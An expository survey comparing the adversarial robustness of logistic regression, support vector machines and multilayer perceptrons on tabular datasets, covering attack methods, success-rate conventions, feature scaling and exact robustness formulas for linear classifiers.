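# Adversarial robustness of logistic regression, support vector machines and multilayer perceptrons on tabular data

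## The classifiers, the attacks and the measures

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a trained classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it developed around images, where a change too faint to see can alter the label a network assigns. Banks, hospitals and insurers mostly work with tabular data, which has records in rows and features in columns. Some features are numerical (income, blood glucose) and others categorical (marital status, type of job), and each has its own meaning and scale. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, describe a typical case in which a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant enters false information until the model accepts it. An altered record is an adversarial example if the alteration is slight and causes the model to get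 the record wrong.

Experiments on small tabular datasets often compare how hard it is to fool logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs) and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The result is usually a percentage, which depends not only on the classifier but also on the attack, the size of the alteration it may make, the units of the features and the records included in the count.

### The classifiers

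Write a record with n numerical features as a vector x, and its class y as +1 or −1. Logistic regression and the linear SVM both compute a score,

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where training fixes the weights w and the offset b. A positive score means class +1, a negative score class −1. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, which is flat: a line for two features, a plane for three.

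What separates the two classifiers is the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, P(y = +1) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))), and minimises the logistic loss

log(1 + e^(−y·s(x))).

The product y·s(x) is positive when the classifier is right and grows as the record moves away from the boundary on the correct side. The logistic loss shrinks as this product grows, but it never quite reaches zero. The linear SVM minimises the hinge loss

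max(0, 1 − y·s(x)),

together with a penalty on large weights, and the combination favours a boundary with a wide margin between the classes. The hinge loss is exactly zero once y·s(x) reaches 1. For an attacker this matters, because many attacks follow the slope of the loss, and on a record that the SVM classifies comfortably there is no slope to follow. Researchers speak of gradient masking when an attack fails for want of informative gradients although adversarial examples exist. Scholten (2026), in *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, a bachelor thesis from Leiden, moves records along the linear SVM's weight vector instead, which avoids the flat stretch.

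A kernel SVM replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to the training records t₁, …, tₘ, whose classes are y₁, …, yₘ:

s(x) = α₁y₁K(t₁, x) + … + αₘyₘK(tₘ, x) + b.

The kernel K measures the similarity between two records. A common choice is K(t, x) = exp(−γ‖t − x‖²), which is 1 when the records coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This kernel allows the boundary to curve. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear SVM in its comparison of attacks, on the grounds that the kernel version relies on quadratic programming and does not support backpropagation of a loss. This limit comes from the usual software rather than the mathematics, since the score above has a gradient at every x. Published results for "the SVM" may therefore apply only to flat boundaries.

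The MLP stacks several linear maps with a simple nonlinear function φ between them:

h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, Z(x) = W_k h_{k−1} + b_k.

The usual φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Z(x) contains one number per class, called a logit, and a final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits serves as the score s(x), and the usual cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss of that difference. Without hidden layers, the network reduces to logistic regression. Even a small network has far more adjustable parameters than logistic regression. The one Scholten trained on five features, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, has 2,530 (calculated from the layer sizes), while logistic regression on the same features has six.

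### Distances and budgets

The attacks below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. Each turns a record x into x + δ, and the size of δ depends on the distance used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three distances in common use. The ℓ0 distance is the number of altered features, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two records, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature. If an attack moves one feature by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ0 distance is 2, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4. An ℓ∞ limit does not restrict how many features change, so an attack with a limit of 0.3 can move every feature by 0.3, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.85 in a table with eight features and 1.64 in one with thirty.

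Some attacks work within a fixed budget ε, the largest alteration they may make. They look for the δ that raises the loss most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Others have no budget and look for the minimal perturbation, the smallest alteration that changes the decision:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to a changed decision at x + δ.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, calls attacks with a perturbation budget ε bounded and those without one unbounded. The success rate of a bounded attack measures the model's vulnerability at that ε. An unbounded attack is almost guaranteed to succeed, because if features may take any value, some change will reverse the decision of any linear classifier with a nonzero weight. The informative measure for these attacks is the distance between the original and altered inputs. A success rate below 100%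 usually reflects the search, or limits on the features' ranges, more than the model.

### Attacks with a fixed budget

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign for each feature, and moves every feature by the full budget in that direction:

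x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

In practice, one then clips the result to each feature's permitted range. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains this step for pixel values.

For example, a logistic regression has three features scaled to the range 0–1, weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no offset. A record (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) of class +1 has a score of 1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the features with positive weights by ε and raises the one with a negative weight by ε. With ε = 0.3 the record becomes (0.2, 0.6, −0.1), clipping raises the last value to 0, and the score falls to −0.2, so the record is misclassified. With ε = 0.2 the score falls to 0.1 and the predicted class doesn't change. Because the score is linear, no other change of the same ℓ∞ size would have lowered it further. This isn't guaranteed for an MLP, because its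 gradient varies with the input and the best direction at x may be a poor one a full step away.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many short steps. It starts at a random point in the box that extends ε to either side of x in every feature. At each step, it computes the gradient and takes a signed step of size α, smaller than the box. If the step carries any feature outside the box, the attack projects it back, which under the ℓ∞ distance means cutting the value off at xᵢ − ε or xᵢ + ε. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a projection that also enforces the limits of valid data. After a set number of steps, the attack restarts from another random point, and it finally keeps the result with the highest loss.

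The number of restarts needed has to be found by experiment. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, which suggests that a few restarts would be enough for their image networks. Tabular experiments use modest settings. Scholten takes five steps of size 2ε/5 from each of five starting points, so a single run can move just far enough to cross the box. He and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and α to 0.1. The gradient of a linear score has the same sign at every point, so PGD, given enough steps, ends in the same corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step. If PGD clearly beats FGSM on a model, the model's gradients must vary within the box.

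### Attacks that seek the minimal perturbation

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, starts from the geometry of a flat boundary. The shortest way from x to the boundary runs along the weight vector, and the step that gets there is

δ = −(s(x)/‖w‖₂²) · w.

When the boundary is curved, the attack treats the score as linear for one step at a time. It takes the gradient of the score at the current point as w, steps to where the boundary would be if the score were linear, and repeats with a new gradient until the decision changes. Because this tends to end on the boundary, the attack then lengthens the total alteration slightly, by 2% in the original experiments and by one millionth in those of He and colleagues. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest alteration that changes the decision.

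In the three-feature example, DeepFool's alteration is about (−0.305, 0.152, −0.076). Its ℓ2 length is 0.35, well below the 0.47 of the successful FGSM alteration after clipping, but its largest single change is 0.305, just above the budget within which FGSM succeeded. Each attack makes the smaller alteration when measured by the distance it was built for, so a table that reports only ℓ2 or only ℓ∞ will favour one of them.

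The choice of attack can also distort how robust a model appears. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured the average perturbation as a fraction of the length of the image vector. It was 0.11 with DeepFool and 0.39 with FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images. The network would seem more than three times as robust if it were tested only with FGSM.

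Carlini and Wagner treat the problem as one of optimisation. Their attack minimises distance and misclassification together, in a single objective:

‖δ‖₂² + c · z(x + δ).

The term z is positive while the model still gives the original class and falls as the record approaches the boundary. For a two-class score, one can take z = max(0, y·s(x + δ)). The constant c sets the weight of z relative to the size of δ. If c is too small, shrinking δ lowers the objective more than crossing the boundary does, and the record keeps its original class. If c is too large, the record crosses the boundary but moves further than necessary. The attack runs gradient descent for one value of c, raises c after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the closest adversarial example it has found. He and colleagues allowed ten iterations and ten search steps from an initial c of 0.01. With so few iterations,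 a failure may only mean that the optimisation stopped early.

The fifth attack, LowProFool, is the only one of these that its inventors designed for tables. Ballet and colleagues reason that an expert who checks a loan application will look hard at income and barely at the number of pets, so a fraudster should prefer to alter features nobody checks. They give each feature j an importance vⱼ, which they take from the absolute correlation between that feature and the class, and use gradient descent to minimise

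L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖₂.

Here t is the class the attacker wants, λ balances the two aims, and v ⊙ δ is the alteration with each entry multiplied by its feature's importance. After every step, the attack clips each feature to its range in the data. It returns the version with the smallest weighted distance among those that changed the decision.

Features that correlate weakly with the class tend to have little influence on the classifier, so LowProFool has to change them by large amounts. On four credit datasets, its alterations had an average ℓ2 length 1.7 times that of DeepFool's, though they were shorter by the weighted distance. The correlations are only a stand-in for expert judgement, and Ballet and colleagues did not test whether experts would notice the alterations. The method also needs numerical features, and they dropped unordered categories from their experiments.

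### What the percentages count

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test records that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each record within the budget. An experiment can measure accuracy only against the attacks it uses, so the published figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The gap can be large. Defensive distillation, a defence for image networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks on it succeeded every time.

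Studies compute the attack success rate in different ways. Scholten uses the share of initially correctly classified records that the attack turned into errors. The study by He and colleagues divides by all attacked records and counts every one whose predicted class after the attack differs from the true label. Ballet and colleagues also divide by all records, but they count changed decisions, whether or not the original decision was right.

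In an invented example, a model classifies 160 of 200 test records correctly, for a clean accuracy of 80%. An attack turns 120 of the 160 into errors. The rate then depends on what happens to the 40 records that were already wrong. An attack that pushes records away from their true label leaves these 40 wrong, but one that pushes them away from the model's own prediction, as DeepFool does by design, may move them across the decision boundary and make them correct.

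| Way of counting | The 40 errors stay errors | The 40 errors become correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scholten: new errors among records first classified correctly | 120/160 = 75% | 120/160 = 75% |
| He and colleagues: errors after the attack, among all records | 160/200 = 80% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Ballet and colleagues: changed decisions, among all records | 120/200 = 60% | 160/200 = 80% |

Under the rule in the middle row, if an attack defeats two classifiers completely, the more accurate one looks more vulnerable. For example, an attack that reversed every decision this model makes would turn 160 correct answers into errors and 40 errors into correct answers, and would score 80%, the same as the clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also depends on which answers the formula checks. In the table, only 40 records are correct both before and after the attack, which gives 20% in either column. A formula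 that checks only the final answers, like the one Scholten gives for adversarial accuracy, would give 40% in the right-hand column.

Results for attacks that seek the minimal perturbation depend on how the distances are summarised. Ballet and colleagues average over successful attacks only. This is reasonable when nearly all succeed, but it makes an attack that fails on the difficult records appear to need smaller perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the norm of the original record. This does little harm for images, but when a table's features have been centred on their means, an average record has a norm near zero and the ratio becomes very large.

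Scholten plots the distribution of the smallest successful ε across records instead of averaging it. For each record, a binary search between 0 and 4 looks for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. Records that the model already misclassifies get the value 0. The height of the curve at a given ε is the share of records that the model misclassifies either without an attack or after an attack within that budget, so one curve shows the results for every fixed budget. Since the attack can miss adversarial examples, each record's value is only an upper bound on its true minimal perturbation.

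### Scaling, encoding and the size of a budget

The size of a budget of 0.3 depends on how the features are scaled. Raw tables mix dollars, years and laboratory values, so researchers rescale the features before training. Min–max scaling maps the lowest value of each feature to 0 and the highest to 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so one unit is one standard deviation.

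The change that a given ε allows depends on how the features are scaled. In the Diabetes dataset that He and colleagues use, which has 768 patients and eight features, plasma glucose runs from 0 to 199, with a standard deviation of about 32. An attack with ε = 0.3 can change glucose by about 60 units if the features are on a 0–1 scale, but by just under 10 if they are standardised. If a patient's reading is 85, the first attack could raise it to 145, past the limit of 140 that He and colleagues give for a normal result, while the second could raise it only to 95, still within the normal range. A paper would describe both as ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.3.

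The lowest glucose value, 0, marks a missing measurement, and the lowest real reading is 44. Removing the zeros before scaling would cut the range to 155 and the permitted change to about 47 units, even with ε and the attack unchanged. Min–max scaling is prone to this problem because the range depends only on the lowest and highest values.

The measurements of He and colleagues suggest that they used the larger kind of budget. They report how far each attack moved the numerical features, in standard deviations. For FGSM on logistic regression, the values run from 1.1 on German Credit, a set of loan records, to 2.8 on COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk records. Their printed formula sums the shifts over all features, but the values look like averages per feature. On standardised data, a step of 0.3 would move every feature by 0.3 standard deviations, far less than any value they report. Scholten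 standardises the synthetic datasets and raises ε from 0 to 1. On a standardised glucose column, ε = 1 would allow a change of 32 units, about half of what ε = 0.3 allows on the 0–1 scale.

Image research offers little guidance on what a fair perturbation budget would be for tabular data. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits. That argument does not justify changing a patient's glucose reading by a quarter of its range.

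Categorical features must also be converted to numbers, because gradients can be computed only for numerical inputs. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. He et al. chose it over numbering the categories, which would have imposed an order that does not exist. In Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, one-hot encoding turns the eight categorical features into 98 columns, in addition to the four numerical columns.

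To change "single" to "married" in this encoding, an attack must lower one column from 1 to 0 and raise another from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is about 1.41, however trivial the change may be in practice. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack can only reach 0.7 for "single" and 0.3 for "married", which is not a valid marital status and becomes "single" again if the record is converted back by taking the largest value. This is why FGSM and PGD left the categories unchanged in He and colleagues' experiments. If the columns are also standardised, switching on a category that applies to 1% of records counts as a move of ten units, because its column has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

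Fractional values in the category columns can still affect the result, because a classifier computes its score from whatever numbers it receives. An attack may therefore succeed through dozens of small changes to those columns that disappear when the values are converted back to valid categories. Conversion also affects the measured distance. In the Adult experiment, He and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance of 0.56 for FGSM on logistic regression. Moving four numerical features by 0.3 each would give 0.6, whereas moving all 102 columns by 0.3 would give about 3. The reported distance therefore seems to describe the converted records, and a success rate is comparable with it only if the classifier was tested on those same records. Even then, a record with valid categories can describe a person who could not exist.

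## Why these classifiers are compared, and how accurate they are without an attack

The best-known attacks follow gradients, which limits the models they can target. Logistic regression, the linear SVM and the MLP all compute a score that changes gradually with each numerical feature, so an attacker can work out which way to push each value. A decision tree's score can change only when a feature crosses a threshold. If the threshold for glucose is 127, raising glucose from 110 to 120 has no effect. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine hundreds of trees, which makes the steps smaller, but the score is still flat between them. He and colleagues exclude XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, for this reason, although they acknowledge that it performs well on tabular data.

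The excluded tree models can also be attacked. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that propose new attacks on tabular models and counts 61 attacks. Of these, 23 are white-box, 32 need no access to the model's internals, and six need partial knowledge of them. An attack that needs only the model's answers to submitted records works on tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

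It is harder to say how often researchers attack each of the three classifiers, because Dyrmishi and colleagues recorded the attacker's goal, knowledge and methods in each study, but not the type of model attacked. They also left out papers that measure robustness with existing attacks, a group that includes most side-by-side comparisons. They remark that researchers have rarely studied how the choice of model affects robustness in tabular data.

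He and colleagues also wanted to see whether attacks behave differently on linear and non-linear models. Logistic regression and the SVM have linear decision boundaries here, while the MLP's can be curved. Including two linear models provides a useful check. If an attack succeeds on one and fails on the other, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did in these experiments, the shape of the boundary cannot be the reason. Comparisons with the MLP are harder to interpret because it also differs from the other two in its training procedure and number of parameters.

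Unlike the MLP's, logistic regression's robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks can also be measured exactly with FGSM, because no other ℓ∞ attack does better against a linear score. *TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, uses logistic regression as a simple, interpretable baseline and the MLP as a model of medium complexity, alongside two larger neural networks. It does not include an SVM.

Readability is a weaker reason to compare these three classifiers than it first appears. Each weight in a logistic regression gives the effect of one feature on the score, which is partly why the model remains common in credit scoring and medicine. He and colleagues call logistic regression transparent and the linear SVM opaque, but the linear SVM also has one weight per feature and is just as easy to read.

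These classifiers are also compared because they are convenient to build and attack. He et al. took logistic regression and the linear SVM from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, built the MLP in TensorFlow, and ran every attack from a single package, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Small models also take little computation to attack, which matters because PGD computes a gradient dozens of times per record. Scholten timed attacks on TabPFN, a large neural network that is pretrained on synthetic tables and reads the whole training set each time it makes a prediction. Timing FGSM and PGD on a synthetic dataset of 60 records, with six different numbers of features and three repetitions, took 144 minutes. On four of the five real datasets, Scholten ran only FGSM against TabPFN because PGD required too much computation.

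### Accuracy on five common datasets

He and colleagues trained the three classifiers on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The table gives the classifiers' accuracies. The column for the most common class gives the accuracy of a model that predicts that class for everyone, calculated from the precision and recall that He and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Test records | Most common class | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | MLP | Largest gap |
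|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6,513 | 75.9% | 85.26% | 85.35% | 85.23% | 8 records |
| German Credit | 200 | 70.5% | 80.50% | 80.50% | 79.00% | 3 records |
| COMPAS | 1,443 | 72.3% | 79.56% | 79.97% | 81.08% | 22 records |
| Diabetes | 154 | 64.3% | 76.62% | 76.62% | 75.32% | 2 records |
| Breast Cancer | 114 | 62.3% | 98.25% | 97.37% | 97.37% | 1 record |

Within each dataset, the three classifiers' accuracies differ by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The MLP is ahead only on COMPAS, so on the other four datasets its ability to learn a curved decision boundary did not improve accuracy. This may be partly because He and colleagues trained it for only ten passes through the data, in batches of 64. On the 455 training records of Breast Cancer, that is only 80 weight updates.

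Most of these gaps are too small to rank the classifiers. The Breast Cancer test set has 114 records, so each one is worth 0.9 percentage points, and logistic regression leads by a single patient. If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test set is a random sample of n records, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For logistic regression, this gives standard errors of 0.4 percentage points on Adult, 1.1 on COMPAS, 2.8 on German Credit and 3.4 on Diabetes. A measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so the 76.6% on Diabetes is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 83%. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for such cases, is 93.8% to 99.5% for logistic regression on Breast Cancer.

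Comparing two classifiers on the same test records is more precise than these ranges suggest, because only the records that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. On COMPAS, the MLP gets 22 more records right than logistic regression. That lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if exactly one of the two were right on fewer than about 126 records. This number cannot be calculated from the accuracies alone, so even the largest of the five gaps could be due to chance.

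### Where the accuracies diverge

Scholten compared logistic regression, the linear SVM and TabPFN on five numerical datasets. Wisconsin is the same Breast Cancer dataset under another name. Haberman records survival after breast cancer surgery, Spambase contains features of emails, Connectionist Bench contains sonar echoes from rocks and metal cylinders, and Ionosphere contains radar returns.

| Dataset | Test records | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | TabPFN |
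|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 142 | 96.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Haberman | 77 | 71.4% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Spambase | 1,151 | 93.1% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| Connectionist Bench | 52 | 80.8% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| Ionosphere | 88 | 86.4% | 87.5% | 97.7% |

The two linear classifiers are one or two records apart on every dataset except Connectionist Bench, where the SVM leads by almost ten points, or five of the 52 test records. The evidence for the SVM is strongest if it was right on every record that logistic regression classified correctly, plus five more. If the classifiers were equally good, five records on which only one was right would all favour the same classifier with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. Even then, the gap just misses the 5% significance level.

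The datasets in *TabAttackBench* are mostly larger, and here some of the gaps are real.

| Dataset | Test records | Logistic regression | MLP | MLP's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6,513 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 0.0 |
| jm1 | 2,177 | 80.8% | 81.0% | 0.2 |
| COMPAS | 3,329 | 66.5% | 67.4% | 0.8 |
| Wine Quality, red | 320 | 72.2% | 73.4% | 1.3 |
| Breast Cancer | 114 | 93.9% | 97.4% | 3.5 |
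| MiniBooNE | 26,013 | 77.2% | 83.7% | 6.5 |
| Wine Quality, white | 980 | 67.5% | 74.7% | 7.2 |
| phoneme | 1,081 | 71.0% | 78.7% | 7.8 |
| Higgs | 200,000 | 63.7% | 72.3% | 8.7 |
| Electricity | 9,063 | 66.1% | 76.4% | 10.3 |
| house_16H | 4,557 | 70.3% | 85.8% | 15.5 |

On house_16H, the MLP classifies 706 more records correctly than logistic regression, far more than sampling error would explain, so the near-equal accuracies in the first table do not hold for all datasets. When a curved boundary improves accuracy this much, comparing the two models' robustness also means comparing a good classifier with a mediocre one.

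Part of the gap may come from how He and colleagues trained the models. Each model made 20 passes through the data in batches of 512. The 398 training records of Breast Cancer fit into one batch, so logistic regression received only 20 updates, whereas scikit-learn normally continues until the loss stops falling. Logistic regression reached 98.2% on Breast Cancer in the earlier study by He and colleagues and 96.5% in Scholten's thesis, but 93.9% here. The three results span 4.4 points, five times the largest gap between classifiers in the earlier study.

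The two COMPAS results are not comparable, since one version of the dataset has 7,214 records and the other 16,644. In *TabArena*, a benchmark of models for tabular data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks often used the same name for datasets with different preprocessing, features or even targets, which made many comparisons between them invalid. Accuracies, and any robustness figures that depend on them, are therefore best compared within a single study.

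### What equal accuracy leaves open

Similar clean accuracies make robustness results easier to interpret. A model that predicted "no diabetes" for everyone would be right on 64.3% of the Diabetes test records, and no attack could change its predictions. Its robust accuracy would therefore also be 64.3%, which might well be higher than that of a useful classifier. A model that rarely predicts one of the classes can gain some robustness in the same way. This is much less likely to explain a difference in robustness between two classifiers if they have nearly the same clean accuracy and make similar kinds of error.

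They do not always make similar kinds of error. On Diabetes, logistic regression and the linear SVM both classify 118 of the 154 patients correctly, but the precision and recall reported by He and colleagues imply that they reach this total differently:

| Classifier | Patients flagged as diabetic | Missed cases | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
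| Linear SVM | 55 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Logistic regression and the SVM have the same accuracy, but they must disagree on at least ten patients, so their decision boundaries differ. An attacker who wants to make a diabetic patient look healthy has 32 correctly detected cases to target under logistic regression and 37 under the SVM.

Even two classifiers that agree on every record in the data can differ in robustness. Accuracy depends only on the side of the boundary on which each record falls, whereas an attack depends on how far away the boundary is, including in directions where there are no real records. Suppose a table lists the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. After min–max scaling, the two columns are identical, so x₁ = x₂ in every record. Take two linear scores:

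s_A(x) = x₁ − 0.5 and s_B(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5.

On all real records, both scores equal x₁ − 0.5, so the two models make the same predictions and no test on unaltered data could distinguish them. A record with x₁ = x₂ = 0.7 has a score of 0.2 under each model. To change its class under model A, an ℓ∞ attack has to lower x₁ by just over 0.2. Against model B, the attack can lower x₁ and raise x₂ at the same time, which reduces the score by five times the size of the change. A change of just over 0.04 is therefore enough, one-fifth of what model A requires.

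Exact duplicate features are rare, but near-duplicates are common. The 30 features of the Breast Cancer dataset include the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, which rise and fall almost together. The loss, the penalty on large weights and the training time all affect how a classifier divides its weight between such features, but they may barely affect its accuracy.

### Stronger models for tabular data

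Practitioners seeking the highest accuracy today would not usually choose any of the three. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 and ran 16 models on them. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, 30 of the 51 are binary classification tasks. The comparison has no SVM, and it includes linear models (logistic regression, in the classification tasks) only as one of two simple baselines, alongside a nearest-neighbour method.

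The ranking depends on how often each model beats the others across datasets. For binary tasks, Erickson and colleagues compare models by ROC AUC rather than accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive record receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A high rank therefore can't be converted into accuracy points. The ranking also provides little evidence about very small tables, since the study excluded datasets with fewer than 500 training records. Haberman, Connectionist Bench and Ionosphere all fall below that limit.

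In the first release of the benchmark, version 2 of TabPFN led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets within its limits, which include 10,000 training records and 500 features. Some of the benchmark's authors disclose that they also developed TabPFN. Scholten's accuracies only partly match this result. TabPFN beat the better linear classifier by ten percentage points on Ionosphere and by three on Spambase, but it classified one fewer record correctly than logistic regression on Haberman and one fewer than the SVM on Connectionist Bench.

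With enough tuning, MLPs did much better than expected of a mid-level baseline. For most models, Erickson and colleagues tried the default settings and 200 random configurations, and judged each by eight-fold cross-validation, in which every part of the training data serves once as the validation set. CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, ranked first when each model used only its best configuration. When each model could combine several of its configurations in a weighted average, TabM, which combines an ensemble of MLPs in one network, ranked first, followed by the boosted trees of LightGBM and by RealMLP, an MLP with carefully chosen defaults.

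The MLPs in the robustness studies are much simpler. He and colleagues used one small network with fixed settings for all five datasets, and Scholten used one with two hidden layers. In *TabAttackBench*, the MLP still came within 1.3 points of the most accurate of the four models on every dataset except COMPAS, where it was about three points behind. However, the other three models were logistic regression and two transformers, so the MLP was not compared with boosted trees.

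Results for a small, untuned MLP may not apply to the tuned ensembles at the top of the ranking. Testing those ensembles would take more computation but no new kind of attack, because a weighted average of differentiable networks is also differentiable. CatBoost and LightGBM would need attacks that don't use gradients, or adversarial examples generated using another model.

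## What mathematics says about each classifier

The minimal perturbation has an exact formula when the boundary is flat, so researchers can calculate the robustness of logistic regression and the linear SVM from the weights and the records, without running an attack. The curved boundaries of kernel SVMs and MLPs have no such formula, so researchers usually have to bound the minimal perturbation from above with an attack or from below with a proof.

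### The distance to a flat boundary

An alteration δ changes a linear score from s(x) to s(x) + w·δ. Suppose the score is positive and an ℓ∞ attack may change each feature by up to ε. The score falls furthest if the attack moves every feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Feature i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and all the features together take off ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|. The score reaches zero at

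ε = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁,

and any larger change reverses the decision. For an ℓ2 attack, the minimal perturbation is the length of DeepFool's step, |s(x)|/‖w‖₂.

Both formulas are cases of one rule, that the minimal perturbation is |s(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the largest value of w·δ that an alteration δ of size 1 can produce. It equals ‖w‖₁ for alterations measured in ℓ∞ and ‖w‖₂ for those measured in ℓ2.

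A classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and offset −0.5 gives the record (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3.5, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that brings the score to zero has size 0.7/3.5 = 0.2 and changes the record to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The smallest ℓ2 perturbation has size 0.7/2.29 ≈ 0.31, where 2.29 is the length of w. A second classifier, with weights (1, 0, 0) and offset −0.2, puts the original record in the same class.

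| | Weights (2, −1, 0.5) | Weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability of class +1 under logistic regression | 67% | 60% |
| Minimal ℓ∞ perturbation | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Minimal ℓ2 perturbation | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The first classifier is more confident than the second, but an ℓ∞ change half as large can reverse its decision. Multiplying its weights and offset by ten would raise the probability to 99.9% without moving the boundary. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it is more robust than another model.

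The choice of distance can also change the ranking of two linear classifiers. For n features, ‖w‖₁ ranges from ‖w‖₂, when one feature has all the weight, to √n·‖w‖₂, when all the weights have the same magnitude. On the 30 features of Breast Cancer, two classifiers whose boundaries are the same ℓ2 distance from a record could differ by a factor of up to 5.5 in ℓ∞ distance. The linear SVM's wide margin is measured in ℓ2, so it offers no particular protection against FGSM or PGD with an ℓ∞ budget.

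Neither formula contains the loss, so once trained, logistic regression and the linear SVM can differ in robustness only through their learned weights and offset. These usually differ because every training record influences the logistic loss, while records beyond the margin add nothing to the hinge loss. The difference can vanish if a flat boundary separates the training records completely and the penalty on the weights is tiny. Logistic regression then learns very large weights, so the record closest to the boundary dominates its loss and training widens the smallest margin, as it does for the SVM.

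### When FGSM is the best possible attack

Against a linear score, FGSM makes exactly the ℓ∞ perturbation derived above, so no other ℓ∞ attack of the same size beats it. The exception is an input on the flat part of the hinge loss, where the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

Limits on the range of each feature do not change this. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) treats the case in which each feature has its own interval of permitted values. The score is lowest when features with positive weights are at the bottom of their intervals and features with negative weights are at the top, which is where FGSM puts them after clipping. However, the simple division then gives only a lower bound on the budget needed. If the third feature of the example record is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the score under the first classifier is 0.55 and the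 division gives 0.157. But the third feature can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero, so the other two have to move further, and the attack needs a budget of 0.167.

The result does not hold when rules link features. If two one-hot columns must add up to 1, or a total must equal the sum of its parts, the change FGSM picks may produce a record that could not exist.

The formula also gives robust accuracy directly. Without range limits, a linear classifier's robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test records for which

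y·s(x) > ε‖w‖₁.

Scholten placed no limits on the features, so for the two linear models in the thesis, a single division per record could have replaced the binary search. It would have returned the exact value, which is enough to assess the record at every budget.

### Worst-case losses and regularisation

A defender can build the attack into training by minimising the loss that each record would have after the worst permitted alteration. For most models this means running an attack at every training step. For linear models the worst case is again a formula, because both losses rise as y·s(x) falls, and an ℓ∞ attack can lower y·s(x) by at most ε‖w‖₁. The worst-case logistic loss is

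log(1 + e^(−(y·s(x) − ε‖w‖₁))),

and the worst-case hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y·s(x) + ε‖w‖₁).

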